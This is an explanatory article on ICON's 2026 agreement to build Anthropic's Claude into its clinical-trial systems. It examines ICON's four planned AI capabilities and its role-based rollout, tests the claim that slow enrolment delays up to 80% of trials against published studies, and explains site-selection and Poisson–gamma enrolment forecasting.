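# ICON's agreement with Anthropic to use Claude in clinical trials

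## What ICON and Anthropic agreed

On 28 July 2026 ICON, a Dublin company that runs clinical trials for drug makers, announced a "multi-year collaboration" with Anthropic, an American AI company (ICON, 2026). Under the agreement, ICON will build Claude, Anthropic's main product, into its trial systems and give staff access to Claude according to their jobs. Claude is a language model, a system trained on text to read, write and reason in language and code. Clinical trials test in patients whether a new medicine works and is safe, and a firm that drug makers hire to run them is called a contract research organisation, or CRO.

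In the same release, Pip White, who heads Anthropic in Ireland, the UK and northern Europe, explained the deal by arguing that the obstacle keeping medicines from patients is far too often "operational, not scientific". White cited slow patient enrolment as an example and said it delays up to 80% of trials. How much Claude could change this depends on how a trial runs and who controls each part of it.

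### Who does what in a clinical trial

The sponsor, usually a drug maker, pays for the trial and answers to regulators for patient safety and data quality, even if it has hired a CRO to do nearly everything. ICON's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists trial management, consulting, contract staffing, data services and laboratory work among the services clients can buy, together or separately.

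The patients are treated at sites, which are hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices, and not by the sponsor or the CRO. Each site has an investigator, the doctor in charge of the trial there. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration decide whether a trial may go ahead, can inspect it while it runs, and judge the results afterwards. An ethics committee independent of the sponsor must also approve the trial on the patients' behalf.

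The work goes roughly in this order:

1. The sponsor writes the protocol, often with the CRO's help. This document fixes who may join, what treatment they get, what the doctors measure and when, how many patients the trial needs and how statisticians will analyse the results. A formal change after approval is a protocol amendment, and it often has to go through review again.
2. The sponsor or the CRO chooses sites. It asks each one how many suitable patients it sees, what staff and equipment it has, and which competing trials it already runs. From the answers it estimates whether the chosen sites can fill the trial in time. The trade calls this estimate feasibility.
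3. Study start-up follows. Site by site, the CRO negotiates a contract and a budget, assembles the papers that regulators and ethics committees require, trains the staff and arranges supplies of the drug.
4. The sites enrol patients. Staff go through medical records for people who seem to meet the entry criteria (prescreening), explain the trial to them, obtain their consent and run tests to confirm that they qualify.
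5. Patients take the study drug, or whatever the sponsor is comparing it with, and return for visits. The CRO's clinical research associates, or CRAs, monitor the sites, checking data, consent forms and conduct. Safety staff collect and assess reports of side effects, a job known as pharmacovigilance.
6. After the last visit, data staff chase gaps and contradictions and close the database. Programmers and statisticians then run the planned analysis.
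7. The sponsor or the CRO writes up the results in a clinical study report, which the sponsor sends to regulators if it wants permission to sell the drug.

The steps overlap a good deal. One hospital may be enrolling its tenth patient while another is still arguing over its contract.

A CRO takes part in every step of a trial but fully controls very few of them. It can draft a site contract in an hour, but it doesn't control how quickly the hospital's lawyers review it, when the ethics committee meets, or whether an eligible patient agrees to take part. So faster work at ICON shortens a trial only where everyone else is waiting for that work.

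### The four capabilities

ICON's main promise is to develop "four production capabilities" in Orbis, its AI agent platform, with support from Anthropic. An agent here is a language model set up to use tools to carry out several steps of a task, within defined permissions. In software, a "production" capability is one in daily use rather than in a pilot.

One capability covers site intelligence and study planning (step two above). Claude is to add its reasoning to two existing ICON tools, OneSearch and OnePlan, to improve site selection and feasibility estimates. OneSearch predates the deal. In January 2025, ICON counted it among its established AI tools and described it as a way to search ICON and industry data on each site's capabilities, experience and performance.

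Another is predictive intelligence for trials already under way. Orbis is to detect enrolment risks, trends and other warning signs in real time. It might, for example, alert staff that sites in one country are falling behind plan, early enough to open more sites elsewhere.

Protocol optimisation comes at the start. ICON wants to use AI to help design protocols and model scenarios, which would let planners compare several versions of a trial before the sponsor commits to one. Its stated aims are fewer amendments and a quicker start-up.

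The remaining item, which ICON calls ecosystem integration, would let staff at its drug-maker clients reach ICON's insights from within Claude instead of an ICON system. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent a year buying biology talent* called this the strategically odd part of the deal, since a CRO's advantage lies in its private knowledge of trials and ICON is choosing to offer that through another company's product. The choice looks less odd if those clients will be using Claude anyway. Bristol Myers Squibb signed a company-wide agreement with Anthropic in May 2026, according to Fierce Biotech's *Icon inks Anthropic partnership to deploy Claude into clinical trials*, and the chief executive of Novartis has since joined Anthropic's board.

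Given White's argument about enrolment, the gap in ICON's list is a tool for finding eligible patients in medical records. That search is much of the work of enrolment, and the sites hold the records. Better sites, earlier warnings and a more workable protocol should all help a trial fill up, but only indirectly.

### Who gets Claude

ICON's rollout of Claude is by role, and not all of its employees are about to receive it. The company employed about 40,200 people in 55 countries at the end of June 2026. The Next Web's report describes the rollout by role correctly, but it can suggest that everyone will soon have Claude because it treats the 40,200 employees as the test of whether Claude makes staff more productive.

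ICON announced a narrower "targeted, role-based rollout". Developers get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. "Knowledge teams" get the general version of Claude, and scientific and clinical teams get Claude Science, a workbench for researchers.

Barry Balfe, ICON's chief executive, was blunter two days later on a call with investment analysts. He did not favour "wanton adoption of generic technologies rolled out to 40,000 people", according to AllMind's transcript, *ICLR Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). He said many companies, including drug makers, were using too many tokens (the units of text by which AI firms usually charge) with too little to show for it. He said ICON would instead put the models at the back end of particular work processes.

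Balfe's objection fits poorly with ICON's announcement five weeks earlier, on 22 June, that it was extending Microsoft 365 Copilot, a very generic AI assistant for office software, to every employee (ICON, 2026). The objection makes sense as a statement about where ICON expects Claude to justify its cost, but it does not describe everything the company buys.

ICON did not say how many people are in any of the three groups that will get Claude, and "knowledge teams" could mean a few hundred people or many thousands. ICON also hires out staff to work within a sponsor's own operation, and it did not say in the release whether they would use Claude there.

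### Orbis before Claude

The agreement adds Claude to Orbis, a platform ICON was already using. ICON's *Meet Orbis*, an undated product page that doesn't mention Claude or Anthropic, describes agents that search ICON's procedures, templates and document stores and give the source of each answer. The agents also write first drafts and, under a person's direction, carry out routine steps such as filing a document or updating a status. Staff reach them through a single Orbis screen or inside the ICON software they already use. ICON says that its experts review and finalise every output.

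One agent helps prepare site contracts. After lawyers negotiate a master contract, the agent copies the agreed wording, including tracked changes, into the template for each country where the trial will run. ICON's start-up lawyers then check and finish the results. ICON says the agent can update up to 60 country templates in minutes, a task that takes days by hand. Another agent helps legal and procurement staff compare contracts and see what an amendment changes. A third answers questions about ICON's own procedures. CodeGen, which is used in the closing stage of a trial, turns written specifications into statistical programs. ICON also claims that safety reports that once took hours now take minutes.

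These figures come from a sales page. ICON does not say how many trials they are based on, and it does not count the time reviewers spend on the drafts. Even when a template is ready in minutes, it takes more work to reach a contract that a hospital has signed. Brian Mallon, who runs ICON's site and patient services, said in an interview quoted in Applied Clinical Trials' *ICON Selects Microsoft as Preferred Technology Partner to Scale Agentic AI Platform* (2026) that tools that bring up previously agreed wording can ease a negotiation, but that the details matter. He said the tool should give the site the version it signed last time, so that its staff do not have to look for it.

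The 30% time saving on contracts that Balfe cited on the July call was probably largely a target, though it sounded like something ICON had already achieved. He said that Smart Draft, ICON's contract-drafting tool, would now use Claude to build on progress in "taking 30% out of the time" of negotiating trial contracts. According to Edgeman's (2026) summary of the October call, *What Icon (ICLR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, the tool had helped to cut the time for site contracts by 10% over the year, and ICON was aiming for another 20%.

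Before the deal, Orbis mostly handled documents and code. ICON listed monitoring, decision-making and predictive insights as still to come, and those are closer to what it has now promised to build with Anthropic.

Balfe, who became chief executive in October 2025, set out ICON's AI strategy on 28 May 2026, two months before the Anthropic announcement. In prepared remarks, he named three areas (ICON, 2026): an "intelligence layer" to connect expertise, data and AI across a trial; the automation of repetitive work; and agents for particular trial tasks. Orbis was to be the "agent-of-agents" that would help staff navigate ICON's scattered data sources. ICON organised the Microsoft announcement in June and the Anthropic one in July around the same three areas. In June it also promised AI-assisted protocol design with scenario modelling, and the "real-time detection of risks, trends and operational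 signals". It repeated both promises in July, adding the word "enrolment" to the quoted phrase.

ICON had therefore planned at least two of the four capabilities before it named Anthropic as a partner. The deal gives it a particular model and access to the people who make it. ICON might have built some version of these tools anyway, so any later improvement may not be due to Claude.

The May call is better known for ICON's accounting errors. An internal investigation had found that ICON overstated its revenue by 0.8% in 2023 and 1.1% in 2024, and Fierce Biotech's *Icon names Microsoft tech partner as Q1 results grow analyst confidence* reports that the company restated its accounts for both years. The errors concerned when ICON booked its revenue and had nothing to do with AI. Still, nearly every number about Orbis also comes from ICON, so a reader may reasonably want outside confirmation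 before relying on one.

### Microsoft's part and Claude's part

In the June agreement, ICON made Microsoft "a preferred technology partner". Besides Copilot, Microsoft supplies cloud computing and the software for what ICON calls a modern data layer, which is meant to connect ICON's clinical, operational and business records and control access to them.

When asked about Anthropic on the July call, Balfe would not discuss it in isolation and described the Microsoft and Anthropic deals as parts of one structure. He called Microsoft "the foundation", largely there to gather ICON's data in one place with a "unified ontology", an agreed set of names and relations that gives each term the same meaning in every system. He said the Anthropic deal is about "building a better intelligence layer" on top.

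Suppose a project manager wants to know which hospitals in a trial are likely to miss their enrolment targets. The contract dates are in one system, the patient counts in another and the CRAs' visit reports in a third, and the same hospital may appear under three different names. No model can give a dependable answer until somebody has joined those records. A language model can then read the visit reports, find that a study nurse has left, and connect that to the falling patient counts, which a forecasting formula can't do on its own. The quality of the answer depends on both the joined records and the model, and a mistake in the records will carry through into the model's fluent prose.

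The division between Microsoft and Claude is less clear in the documents than it was on the call. In June ICON put Microsoft's data work under the heading "Intelligence Layer", the same phrase Balfe used for Claude in July. Microsoft also supplies tools for building the agents. Broadly, Microsoft still holds and organises the data and Claude interprets it, but the work described is a better basis for comparing the two announcements than the labels are.

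On the call, Balfe also sorted AI into four kinds: machine learning, which predicts; generative AI, which drafts; the large language models that drive the drafting; and agents, which people can hand whole processes to. These overlap, but the distinction between predicting and drafting is useful. Balfe described OneSearch as a set of predictive models that show which sites suit which trials. Those models forecast without Claude, so it is unclear what a language model adds to them for site selection.

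Balfe's main example of using agents was Meridian, ICON's system for the CRAs who monitor sites. A CRA now does a lot of paperwork before each visit. As Balfe described it, Meridian gives each CRA a home page based on their workload and the documents they are allowed to see. It also points out risks at the site, helps draft documents, and suggests how long the visit should last and whether to bring a colleague. Balfe said the project was moving from planning into execution.

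The agreement creates a commercial tension for ICON, which Balfe had acknowledged in May. A CRO earns much of its money from its staff's work, so if software writes the clinical study reports and does more of the programming, ICON may have less work to bill for. ICON conceded that AI could "dilute certain revenue streams over time" but expected new opportunities to offset the loss, most of all for CROs with the scale to build their own platforms. ICON therefore has a motive to use Claude to improve things it can charge more for, such as speed and predictability, as well as to cut hours.

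### What the companies have not disclosed

The Next Web credited ICON with describing a deployment, whereas most such announcements describe an ambition. That is fair for the rollout by role, where ICON at least named the products and the groups who will use them, but generous for the four capabilities. ICON described those in the future tense and gave no dates or targets that clients could hold it to, such as a percentage reduction in amendments or a number of weeks cut from start-up.

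Neither company has disclosed what ICON is paying, or whether any money depends on results. ICON has said the agreement is "multi-year" but has not given its exact length.

The release does not cover exclusivity, but other evidence suggests the arrangement is not exclusive. When ICON signed with Microsoft, it kept "access to other frontier models", meaning the most capable general AI systems available. Balfe called Claude "the frontier model" in ICON's workflows, which suggests it is ICON's first choice but is not a contractual promise to use nothing else. Anthropic sells directly to the kind of drug makers that hire ICON, and nothing public indicates that it has agreed not to work with ICON's competitors.

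Michael Ryskin, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Balfe on the July call what the collaboration would produce, when, and how the results might affect the business. Balfe answered the first question at some length but gave no date.

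## Whether enrolment delays up to 80% of trials

In ICON's release, White called enrolment "one of the biggest bottlenecks in clinical development" and said it "causes delays in up to 80% of trials". Neither company gave a source for the number. Taken literally, "up to 80%" covers any share from zero to 80%, which makes the claim hard to disprove. Most readers will take it as the checkable claim that about four in five trials run late because patients join too slowly.

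### Where the figure comes from

The 80% figure is much older than the deal. It goes back at least to *Good retention starts with good recruitment* (2005), an article for staff at trial sites, which opens by stating that four out of five studies miss their recruitment timelines. The article cites a 2001 guide to patient recruitment from CenterWatch, a trade publisher, and a 2002 paper from IBM, but doesn't give the number of trials counted or how late a trial had to be. The opening sentence also attributes only about half of all study delays to recruitment, a qualification people tend to leave out when they use the number now.

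Since then, writers have attached roughly the same percentage to at least four different things:

- **Trials that miss their enrolment deadline.** Clinical Trials Arena, a trade site, put these at nearly 80% in about 2012, without a source. Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019*, repeated the figure in a scientific journal, citing a paper on feasibility and a page from a trade magazine.
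- **Trials that finish late for any reason.** The figure is again nearly 80% in Clinical Leader's *Considerations For Improving Patient Recruitment Into Clinical Trials*, with a fifth of those trials late by six months or more.
- **Trials that run late because of recruitment.** This is White's version. It also appears, as "over 80%", in the journal article *Enhancing Patient Centricity and Advancing Innovation in Clinical Research*.
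- **Trials that recruitment problems either delay or close.** Antidote's *25+ useful clinical trial recruitment statistics for better results*, a page from a company that finds patients for trials, gives approximately 80% for the two together.

The four figures are unlikely to all be 80%, because they measure different things. A trial can miss its enrolment deadline by three weeks and still finish on time by closing its database faster. Another can enrol on schedule but finish late because the study drug arrived late, and a trial that closes early is never completed.

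Other sources give figures for related measures. Reuters Events' *Patient enrollment best practice model significantly improves timeline outcomes* (2006) reports that 85% of trials were not completed on time. *Recruitment of low-income pregnant women into a dietary and dental care intervention* cites a 2015 systematic review for the figure that 86% of trials miss their recruitment goals in the time allowed. It also reports, from the same review, that 19% of trials either stopped early because they had too few patients or finished with only 85% of the number they expected. The 86% and 19% figures both describe recruitment failure, though the first is more than four times the second.

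### The 2012 Tufts study

An actual count of trials is harder to find than a percentage. The best-known count comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD), a research group in Boston that collects performance data from drug companies. *Enrollment Performance* (Getz, 2012) describes data from ten drug companies and two large CROs on 151 trials that ran between 2008 and 2010 at nearly 16,000 sites. All were either phase II trials, which look for early signs that a drug works, or phase III trials, the large ones that regulators mostly rely on for approval. The typical trial ran in 11 countries.

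Of these trials, 53% took longer than planned to complete enrolment, and one in six took more than twice as long as planned.

Low enrolment at individual sites explains some of this. Of the sites that were ready to start, 11% never enrolled a patient. Including these, 48% of all sites fell short of their enrolment target. The average trial screened 928 people and enrolled 622, of whom 516 stayed to the end.

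Getz set out partly to correct another popular statistic, that 20% of sites enrol nobody. That figure came from interviews with managers, presented at a small conference in Philadelphia in 2000, and people in the industry were still citing it as fact twelve years later. The measured share was about half as large. The 80% figure has a similar history and is also too high, according to the companies' own data.

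Getz thought, however, that 53% was probably too low. Sponsors change their timelines during a trial, for instance after a protocol amendment, and the companies in the study had trouble determining how often they had done so and by how much. A trial that met a revised deadline could therefore be counted as on time. For comparison, Getz cited a CenterWatch survey in which several hundred sites reported that more than 90% of trials miss the original timeline in the study contract.

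Tufts CSDD's later summary of this work, *89% of trials meet enrollment, but timelines slip, half of sites under-enroll* (2013), states that timelines typically stretch to nearly double their original length. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, the average overrun ranged from 71% in cancer to 116% in diseases of the nervous system. These averages are hard to reconcile with a sample in which nearly half the trials were on time. If the moderately late trials ran about 50% over, the latest sixth would need to have taken about five times as long as planned for the average overrun to reach 90%. Perhaps Tufts averaged only the late trials. Antidote states that nine out of ten trials end up doubling their timeline, whereas Getz's figure for trials that more than doubled was one in six. Antidote's statistic appears to combine the 89% in Tufts's headline with the near-doubling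 of timelines reported beneath it.

### How the same trials can be 0% or 100% late

Sponsors reporting 53% and sites reporting 90% could both be right, as three hypothetical trials show. Each trial is meant to enrol 300 patients in 12 months.

Trial A takes 13 months. The sponsor of trial B amends the protocol halfway through, resets the plan to 18 months and finishes on the new schedule. Trial C finishes in 12 months, but only because the sponsor opens extra hospitals when the first ones fall behind. In all three trials, the original hospitals take longer to find their patients than their contracts allow.

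| Who is asked, and what counts as late | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor: any overrun of the original plan | Late | Late | On time | 67% |
| Sponsor: more than 10% over the original plan | On time | Late | On time | 33% |
| Sponsor: any overrun of the latest plan | Late | On time | On time | 33% |
| Sponsor: more than 10% over the latest plan | On time | On time | On time | 0% |
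| Original hospitals: any overrun of their contracts | Late | Late | Late | 100% |

The trials are the same in every row; only the tolerance for delay differs. That tolerance matters a good deal in real data too. *Defining dimensions of research readiness* quotes a small survey of primary care trials in which about a third recruited to timetable, a third needed up to 50% more time, and a third needed more than that. About two-thirds of those trials were late if any overrun counts, but only about one-third were if a sponsor accepts overruns of up to 50%.

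White doesn't specify any of these choices. The 80% figure is believable if it describes how trials look to a hospital with a date in its contract. But it is well above what Tufts found, even in 2012, if it describes when sponsors finish enrolling compared with the plans they were working to.

### Newer measurements

Tufts repeated the exercise with 87 trials and announced the results in January 2020. Tufts CSDD's *Drug Developers Are Making Strides in Streamlining Patient Recruitment and Retention* (2020) reports that enrolment took no longer than planned in 77% of studies. The other 23% were late, which is less than half the share in the earlier study and far below 80%.

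Mary Jo Lamberti, who led the work, gave two possible reasons for the rise in an interview for CenterWatch's *Recruitment Rates Rising, but Retention Rates Fall, According to New Study*. She said companies might have become better at recruiting or "could be setting less ambitious targets". The sample included only four of the twenty largest drug companies and one CRO.

The third round, in 2023, drew on 98 studies from 14 drug companies and three CROs. Most studies enrolled more patients than planned, and timelines were shorter than expected, according to *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024). But the sample favoured successful trials because only studies that had completed enrolment could be included, as Applied Clinical Trials' *An Examination of the Use of Patient Recruitment and Retention Tactics* (2024) explains. This excluded trials that gave up for lack of patients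 and those still struggling to fill in early 2023. Each company contributed between five and ten studies, most of the companies were large, and the researchers called this a convenience sample.

Public registries avoid the problem of companies picking their own trials. Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues, who also repeated the 80% figure, analysed industry phase III trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register. The median recruitment period rose from 13 months for trials completed in 2008–2011 to 18 months for those completed in 2016–2019, while median enrolment per site fell from 0.6 to 0.4 patients a month. Only 606 of the 3,652 drug trials had a usable recruitment period on record, so the medians may not represent the rest.

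Over roughly the same years, Tufts found more trials enrolling on time while the registry showed enrolment getting slower. Both can be right if sponsors have learned to plan for longer trials, which is the less flattering of Lamberti's two explanations. If so, enrolling on time is a poor measure of speed. A sponsor that used to plan for 12 months and take 15 would count as improving if it now planned for 18 and took 18, even though enrolment took three months longer.

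The most recent count is from August 2026. *The One-Word Test for Abandoned Clinical Trials* (2026), by Data Lookout, a company that sells alerts on registry changes, found that 28.5% of trials listed as recruiting were past their primary completion date, the day by which the sponsor expected to have the data for the trial's main question. This figure mostly measures neglected paperwork rather than delays. Nobody had edited the records of about 12,400 of these 13,500 trials since that date passed, and some of those trials may have ended years ago.

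Data Lookout also recorded 6,444 changes to trials' completion dates between late March and early August 2026. Sponsors moved the date later in 74% of them, by a median of 153 days. The 74% is a share of date changes, so it doesn't show what share of all trials slipped. The company had expected large industry trials to slip more often than others, but it found almost no difference after adjusting for how long it had tracked each trial.

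Publicly funded trials have a worse record. Reviews of British trials usually count how many reached their planned number of patients, however long they took. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* collects several of these reviews. In the newest, 37% of 379 trials published between 1997 and 2020 fell short, and 20% had to lower their target. An older review of 114 trials found that 69% fell short, about as close to 80% as any of these counts. But these were publicly funded academic trials, which often lacked the recruitment budgets of ICON's usual clients.

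White also names enrolment as the cause of the delays, and the best evidence on that comes from a small study. *Success and failure factors of patient recruitment for industry-sponsored clinical trials* is based on interviews with people who had worked on 34 industry trials in the Nordic countries. Thirteen of the trials (38%) were behind schedule. The interviewees blamed mainly recruitment in nine of those (26% of all the trials), and slow sites, a slow ethics committee or late delivery of the drug in the other four. Thirty-four trials in one region can't settle a worldwide figure, but the study counts late trials separately from those delayed by recruitment, which White's sentence combines. It also supports White's view of the cause, since enrolment was usually the reason these trials ran late.

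### Whether the plans are to blame

Some people in the industry think the statistic reflects unrealistic schedules rather than slow enrolment. ProofPilot's *Plot Twist* compares such scheduling to a running coach promising every amateur a three-hour marathon. The average recreational runner takes about four and a half hours, so nearly everyone will finish late, and the coach is at fault. The argument is a good one, although ProofPilot sells forecasting software and has an obvious interest in making it.

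The usual error is to plan as if every hospital will open on the first day. Suppose hospitals in an earlier trial enrolled one patient a month each, and a planner needs 300 patients in 13 months. The planner divides 300 by 13 and books 24 hospitals. If they open at a steady pace over the first six months, which would be quick, the trial will take fifteen and a half months. The statistics will count it as delayed by enrolment, even though every hospital enrolled patients at the rate the planner assumed.

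Hospitals also overestimate how many eligible patients they have. *Factors associated with clinical trials that fail* (Fogel, 2018), a review of thirty years of literature, describes this as a repeated pattern. *What influences recruitment to randomised controlled trials?*, a review of British publicly funded trials, found that early recruitment was slower than expected in 63% of them. The reason the trials' researchers gave most often was that there were fewer eligible patients than they had thought. In 2012, Getz named more realistic timelines as one of the remedies, alongside simpler protocols and better public education.

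A bad forecast does damage because the sponsor has already hired staff, made drug supplies and perhaps told investors a date. A more accurate forecast can shorten a trial, because a sponsor that knows 24 hospitals are too few can open 30 from the beginning. But it may also only move the deadline, in which case the share of late trials falls and no patient gets a medicine any sooner. This could happen with the Anthropic deal, since two of ICON's four planned capabilities are about planning and early warning. A fall in the share of late trials would therefore be weak evidence that Claude had made anything faster.

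### "Operational, not scientific"

The Next Web noted that White's broader claim does not fit well with Anthropic's recent spending. Over the previous year, the company had paid $400 million for Coefficient Bio, a startup with fewer than ten people, most of them computational biologists who had worked at the drug maker Genentech. It had also hired John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and launched Claude Science. These investments are aimed mainly at discovering drugs, while the ICON deal is about recruitment, paperwork and scheduling.

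The contrast is fair, but it isn't much of a contradiction. A company can think that both problems are worth money. White also said something narrower than the headline version: that the barrier to getting medicines to patients *faster* is far too often operational. That is a claim about speed, and it can be true of the medicines that work while most candidates fail for other reasons. (The Next Web's own figure needs care too. It refers to "the eighteen months a trial loses waiting for patients" without a source, and 18 months happens to be the median length of the whole recruitment period in the registry study. A trial doesn't lose all of that time, since it could never have enrolled everyone on the first day.)

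Most drug candidates that fail late do so for scientific reasons. Fogel reports an analysis by Hwang and colleagues of 640 phase 3 programmes for new drugs, of which 54% failed. Of those failures, 57% were because the drug did not work well enough, 17% were for safety, and 22% were for lack of money. With perfect enrolment, most of the failed drugs would still have failed, but sooner. That would have freed patients and money for other trials, but it would not have brought those drugs to market.

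However, a trial "fails for efficacy" whenever its results do not show convincingly that the drug works. This can happen because the drug is ineffective or because the trial had too few patients to tell. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who recover from 50% to 60%. With about 385 patients on the drug and 385 on a placebo, a trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With half as many patients, the chance falls to about 50%, even though the drug is equally effective.

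Cuts of that size do happen. Data Lookout counted 1,247 cases in which a sponsor lowered its enrolment target, and the median cut was 47% of the planned patients. Some sponsors may have cut their targets because they changed the design or lost interest in the drug, rather than because recruitment was slow. But a cut that deep usually removes much of a trial's power to detect an effect unless the design changes with it.

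Slow enrolment can also end a trial. Fred Hutch, the Seattle cancer centre whose researchers did the study, reported in *Why 1 in 5 cancer clinical trials fizzle* (2015) that nearly 20% of publicly funded cancer trials fail to enrol enough patients to judge the treatment. Fogel cites a separate count of 48,027 patients who had enrolled in trials that closed in 2011 without being able to answer their main question properly.

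Even a trial that survives slow enrolment may have to spend more and drop some of its planned research. STICH, a trial of bypass surgery for heart failure, was planned for 32 sites in the United States and Canada. Too few patients joined, so the organisers expanded to 171 sites around the world, 44 of which never enrolled anybody. To cover the cost, they dropped the imaging studies planned alongside the trial, and then had to pay for the protocol amendments as well.

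Fogel's review doesn't show how many of the roughly 200 efficacy failures were really caused by poor enrolment. I can't put a number on it, but the share is probably small for the kind of trial ICON runs. Tufts reported in 2013 that 89% of trials eventually reached their enrolment target, though some were late, and a large company with a promising phase III drug will normally pay for more sites before it settles for half the patients it planned. Small companies are more exposed. A year's delay can use up their money, and the trial is then counted among the 22% that ended for lack of funding, even though slow enrolment was the cause.

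For a drug that does work, the operational argument is much stronger. McKinsey's *Accelerating clinical trials to improve biopharma R&D productivity* points out that the length of treatment is often fixed. A trial that measures how patients fare after a year on the drug has to follow the last patient for a year. At the best companies, start-up takes about two months and close-out about one, so enrolment offers the most time to save. McKinsey sells advice on saving that time, and many companies take far longer than two months on start-up, but the reasoning holds for most large trials.

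Operational and scientific problems are harder to separate than White's phrase suggests, because scientists write the entry criteria that limit enrolment. Applied Clinical Trials' *Designed for Performance, Part 1* (2026) even calls recruitment "a design outcome, not an operational failure". Drawing on interviews in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, *Exploring reasons for recruitment failure in clinical trials* lists 29 reasons why trials recruit too few participants, including poor funding, slow ethics approval and trial design. In *Solving the problem of clinical research enrollment* (2022), WCG, which sells services to trial sponsors, links lower enrolment rates to more complex protocols and says investigators often commit to studies for which they may have few suitable patients.

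A planner could drop some of those design choices, such as an exclusion copied out of habit from an old protocol, but others follow from the biology. Cancer researchers now divide even common tumours into many rare subtypes, each with its own drug, and a trial of such a drug can take only patients whose tumours carry the right marker. Better software may find more of those patients, and earlier, but it can't increase the number who have that subtype.

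## Choosing sites and forecasting enrolment

The choice of hospitals determines how many eligible patients a trial can reach, and planners must also forecast how fast those hospitals will enrol them. Two of the capabilities ICON is building with Claude, one for planning and one for early warning, apply to this work.

### From a patient count to a plan

Planners start by estimating how many patients could join. Suppose a hospital treats 200 people a year for the disease. If 20% of them meet the entry criteria, half of those live close enough and aren't in another trial, and 30% of those consent, the hospital will enrol six patients a year, or 0.5 a month. Each percentage is partly a guess, and the errors multiply. A planner who assumes 30% eligibility and 40% consent will expect twelve patients a year from the same hospital.

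The planner then lists candidate sites and ranks them, mainly on how many patients they enrolled in similar trials, how quickly they completed contracts and approvals, and how many competing trials they are running. In a guide to feasibility, ICON (2019) recommended checking for competing trials country by country and then site by site, for the particular disease, patient group and type of drug. That detail matters because two breast cancer trials at one hospital may not compete if one takes newly diagnosed patients and the other takes people whose first treatment has failed.

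Questionnaires then go to the sites near the top of the list. Both the questions and the answers can be wrong. In a white paper by IQVIA, a rival CRO, a reviewer describes a survey for a trial that required all patients to be taking a certain drug. Regulators in the country surveyed had not approved the drug, so nobody there could have followed the protocol.

The planner uses the answers to set the number of sites, their opening dates and the enrolment expected from each. Some of this is an optimisation problem. *Optimising Recruitment and Sample Allocation in Multi-Site Rare Disease Studies* (2026) allocates recruitment among hospitals according to their estimated patients and capacity. If several hospitals have enough patients, the method favours those whose investigators have declared an interest, but interest can't make up for a shortage of patients.

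Once the trial opens, someone has to compare actual enrolment with the plan, site by site and in total, and decide whether a shortfall is bad luck or a real problem.

### What ICON has disclosed about its tools

ICON has said much more about OneSearch ("One Search" on its older pages) than about the other tools. Travis Caudill, the ICON vice president who oversees feasibility, explains how it works in *Turning an Ocean of Data Into Actionable Wisdom*, an undated trade article. OneSearch combines ICON's own trial records, partners' data on another 371,000 studies at 183,000 institutions, and Symphony Health's insurance claims data on 317 million patients. ICON's specialists decide which kinds of experience the machine-learning model should prioritise. The tool can rank sites and investigators in as little as 48 hours, and staff then review the list. Reviewers in each country can add local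 knowledge, according to ICON's product page, *One Search*.

Some of those sources have changed since Caudill wrote. ICON sold Symphony Health to HealthVerity, which announced on 8 May 2026 that the purchase was complete (HealthVerity, 2026). ICON may still license the claims data, but it didn't say so when it announced the Anthropic deal. New data will come from Advarra, an ethics-review and trial software company. According to City AM's *ICON and Advarra Introduce New ‘Research-Ready,’ Connected Site Network Model*, this data will give ICON a clearer picture of sites' capacity, workflow and past operations.

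ICON does not have exclusive use of all its own records either. Informa Pharma Intelligence (2021) announced that it would use ICON's data on site activation, cycle times, performance and quality to train its own feasibility product.

ICON's product page for OneSearch lists a 53% cut in the median time to identify sites and a 50% cut in sites that enrol nobody, but gives no method for either figure. Elsewhere ICON puts the second figure at up to 50%. Caudill gives more detail, from a review of 41 studies. The first patient joined on schedule in 75% of the studies that ICON managed with OneSearch, compared with 56% of those it did not manage. The last patient joined on schedule in 69% and 48% of these studies, respectively.

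This comparison can't isolate the effect of OneSearch because the two groups also differed in who ran the trials, and studies weren't assigned to them at random. ICON may also have won easier trials or written more cautious schedules. The article gives inconsistent figures for how long ICON took to finish selecting sites, 30 weeks in one place and about 21 in another.

The enrolment figures are odd too. Caudill says that ICON's sites were 34% more likely to enrol a patient than sites chosen by sponsors, and half as likely to enrol nobody. Both can be true only if about 40% of the sponsors' sites and 20% of ICON's enrolled nobody, whereas Tufts found that 11% of sites did. The most likely explanation is that ICON counted sites early in their trials, when many good ones have yet to enrol anybody. Caudill does say that a related figure, a 47% reduction, covers sites active for at least six months,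 and that the advantage was smaller at three months.

ICON (2026) named OnePlan alongside OneSearch in the July announcement but did not explain what OnePlan calculates or how planners use it now.

ICON has disclosed only slightly more about Orbis predictive intelligence. It has not published what data will trigger an alert, how far ahead the alert will come, or how often alerts will be wrong. As of late November 2026, ICON still listed predictive insights as a future Orbis feature. Edgeman reports that Balfe gave figures for site contracts, programming and study start-up on the October investor call. Edgeman's summary includes no figures for site selection or enrolment forecasts.

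### The Poisson–gamma model

ICON has not said which forecasting method it uses. The standard method in the statistical literature is the Poisson–gamma model, which Anisimov and Fedorov published in 2007. *Enrollment Forecast for Clinical Trials at the Planning Phase* (2023) describes the Poisson–gamma model as an improvement on an earlier model that used a single enrolment rate for all sites.

The name refers to two kinds of chance. Patients arrive at each site at random times but at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. A site that averages 0.5 patients a month enrols two in four months on average, but it may enrol five or none. A gamma distribution describes how the average rate varies between sites. Its curve starts at zero and has a long tail to the right, which suits enrolment because most sites are slow and a few are very fast.

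Two numbers, a shape and a rate, determine the curve. With a shape of 2 and a rate of 4 months, the average site enrols 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 patients a month. About a quarter of sites enrol fewer than 0.25 patients a month, and about one in eleven enrols more than one.

Suppose a trial needs 360 patients and has 60 such sites. Together they enrol 30 a month, so if all of them open on the first day, the trial should fill in 12 months. If they instead open at an even pace over six months, the average site starts three months late, and the trial takes 15 months to fill.

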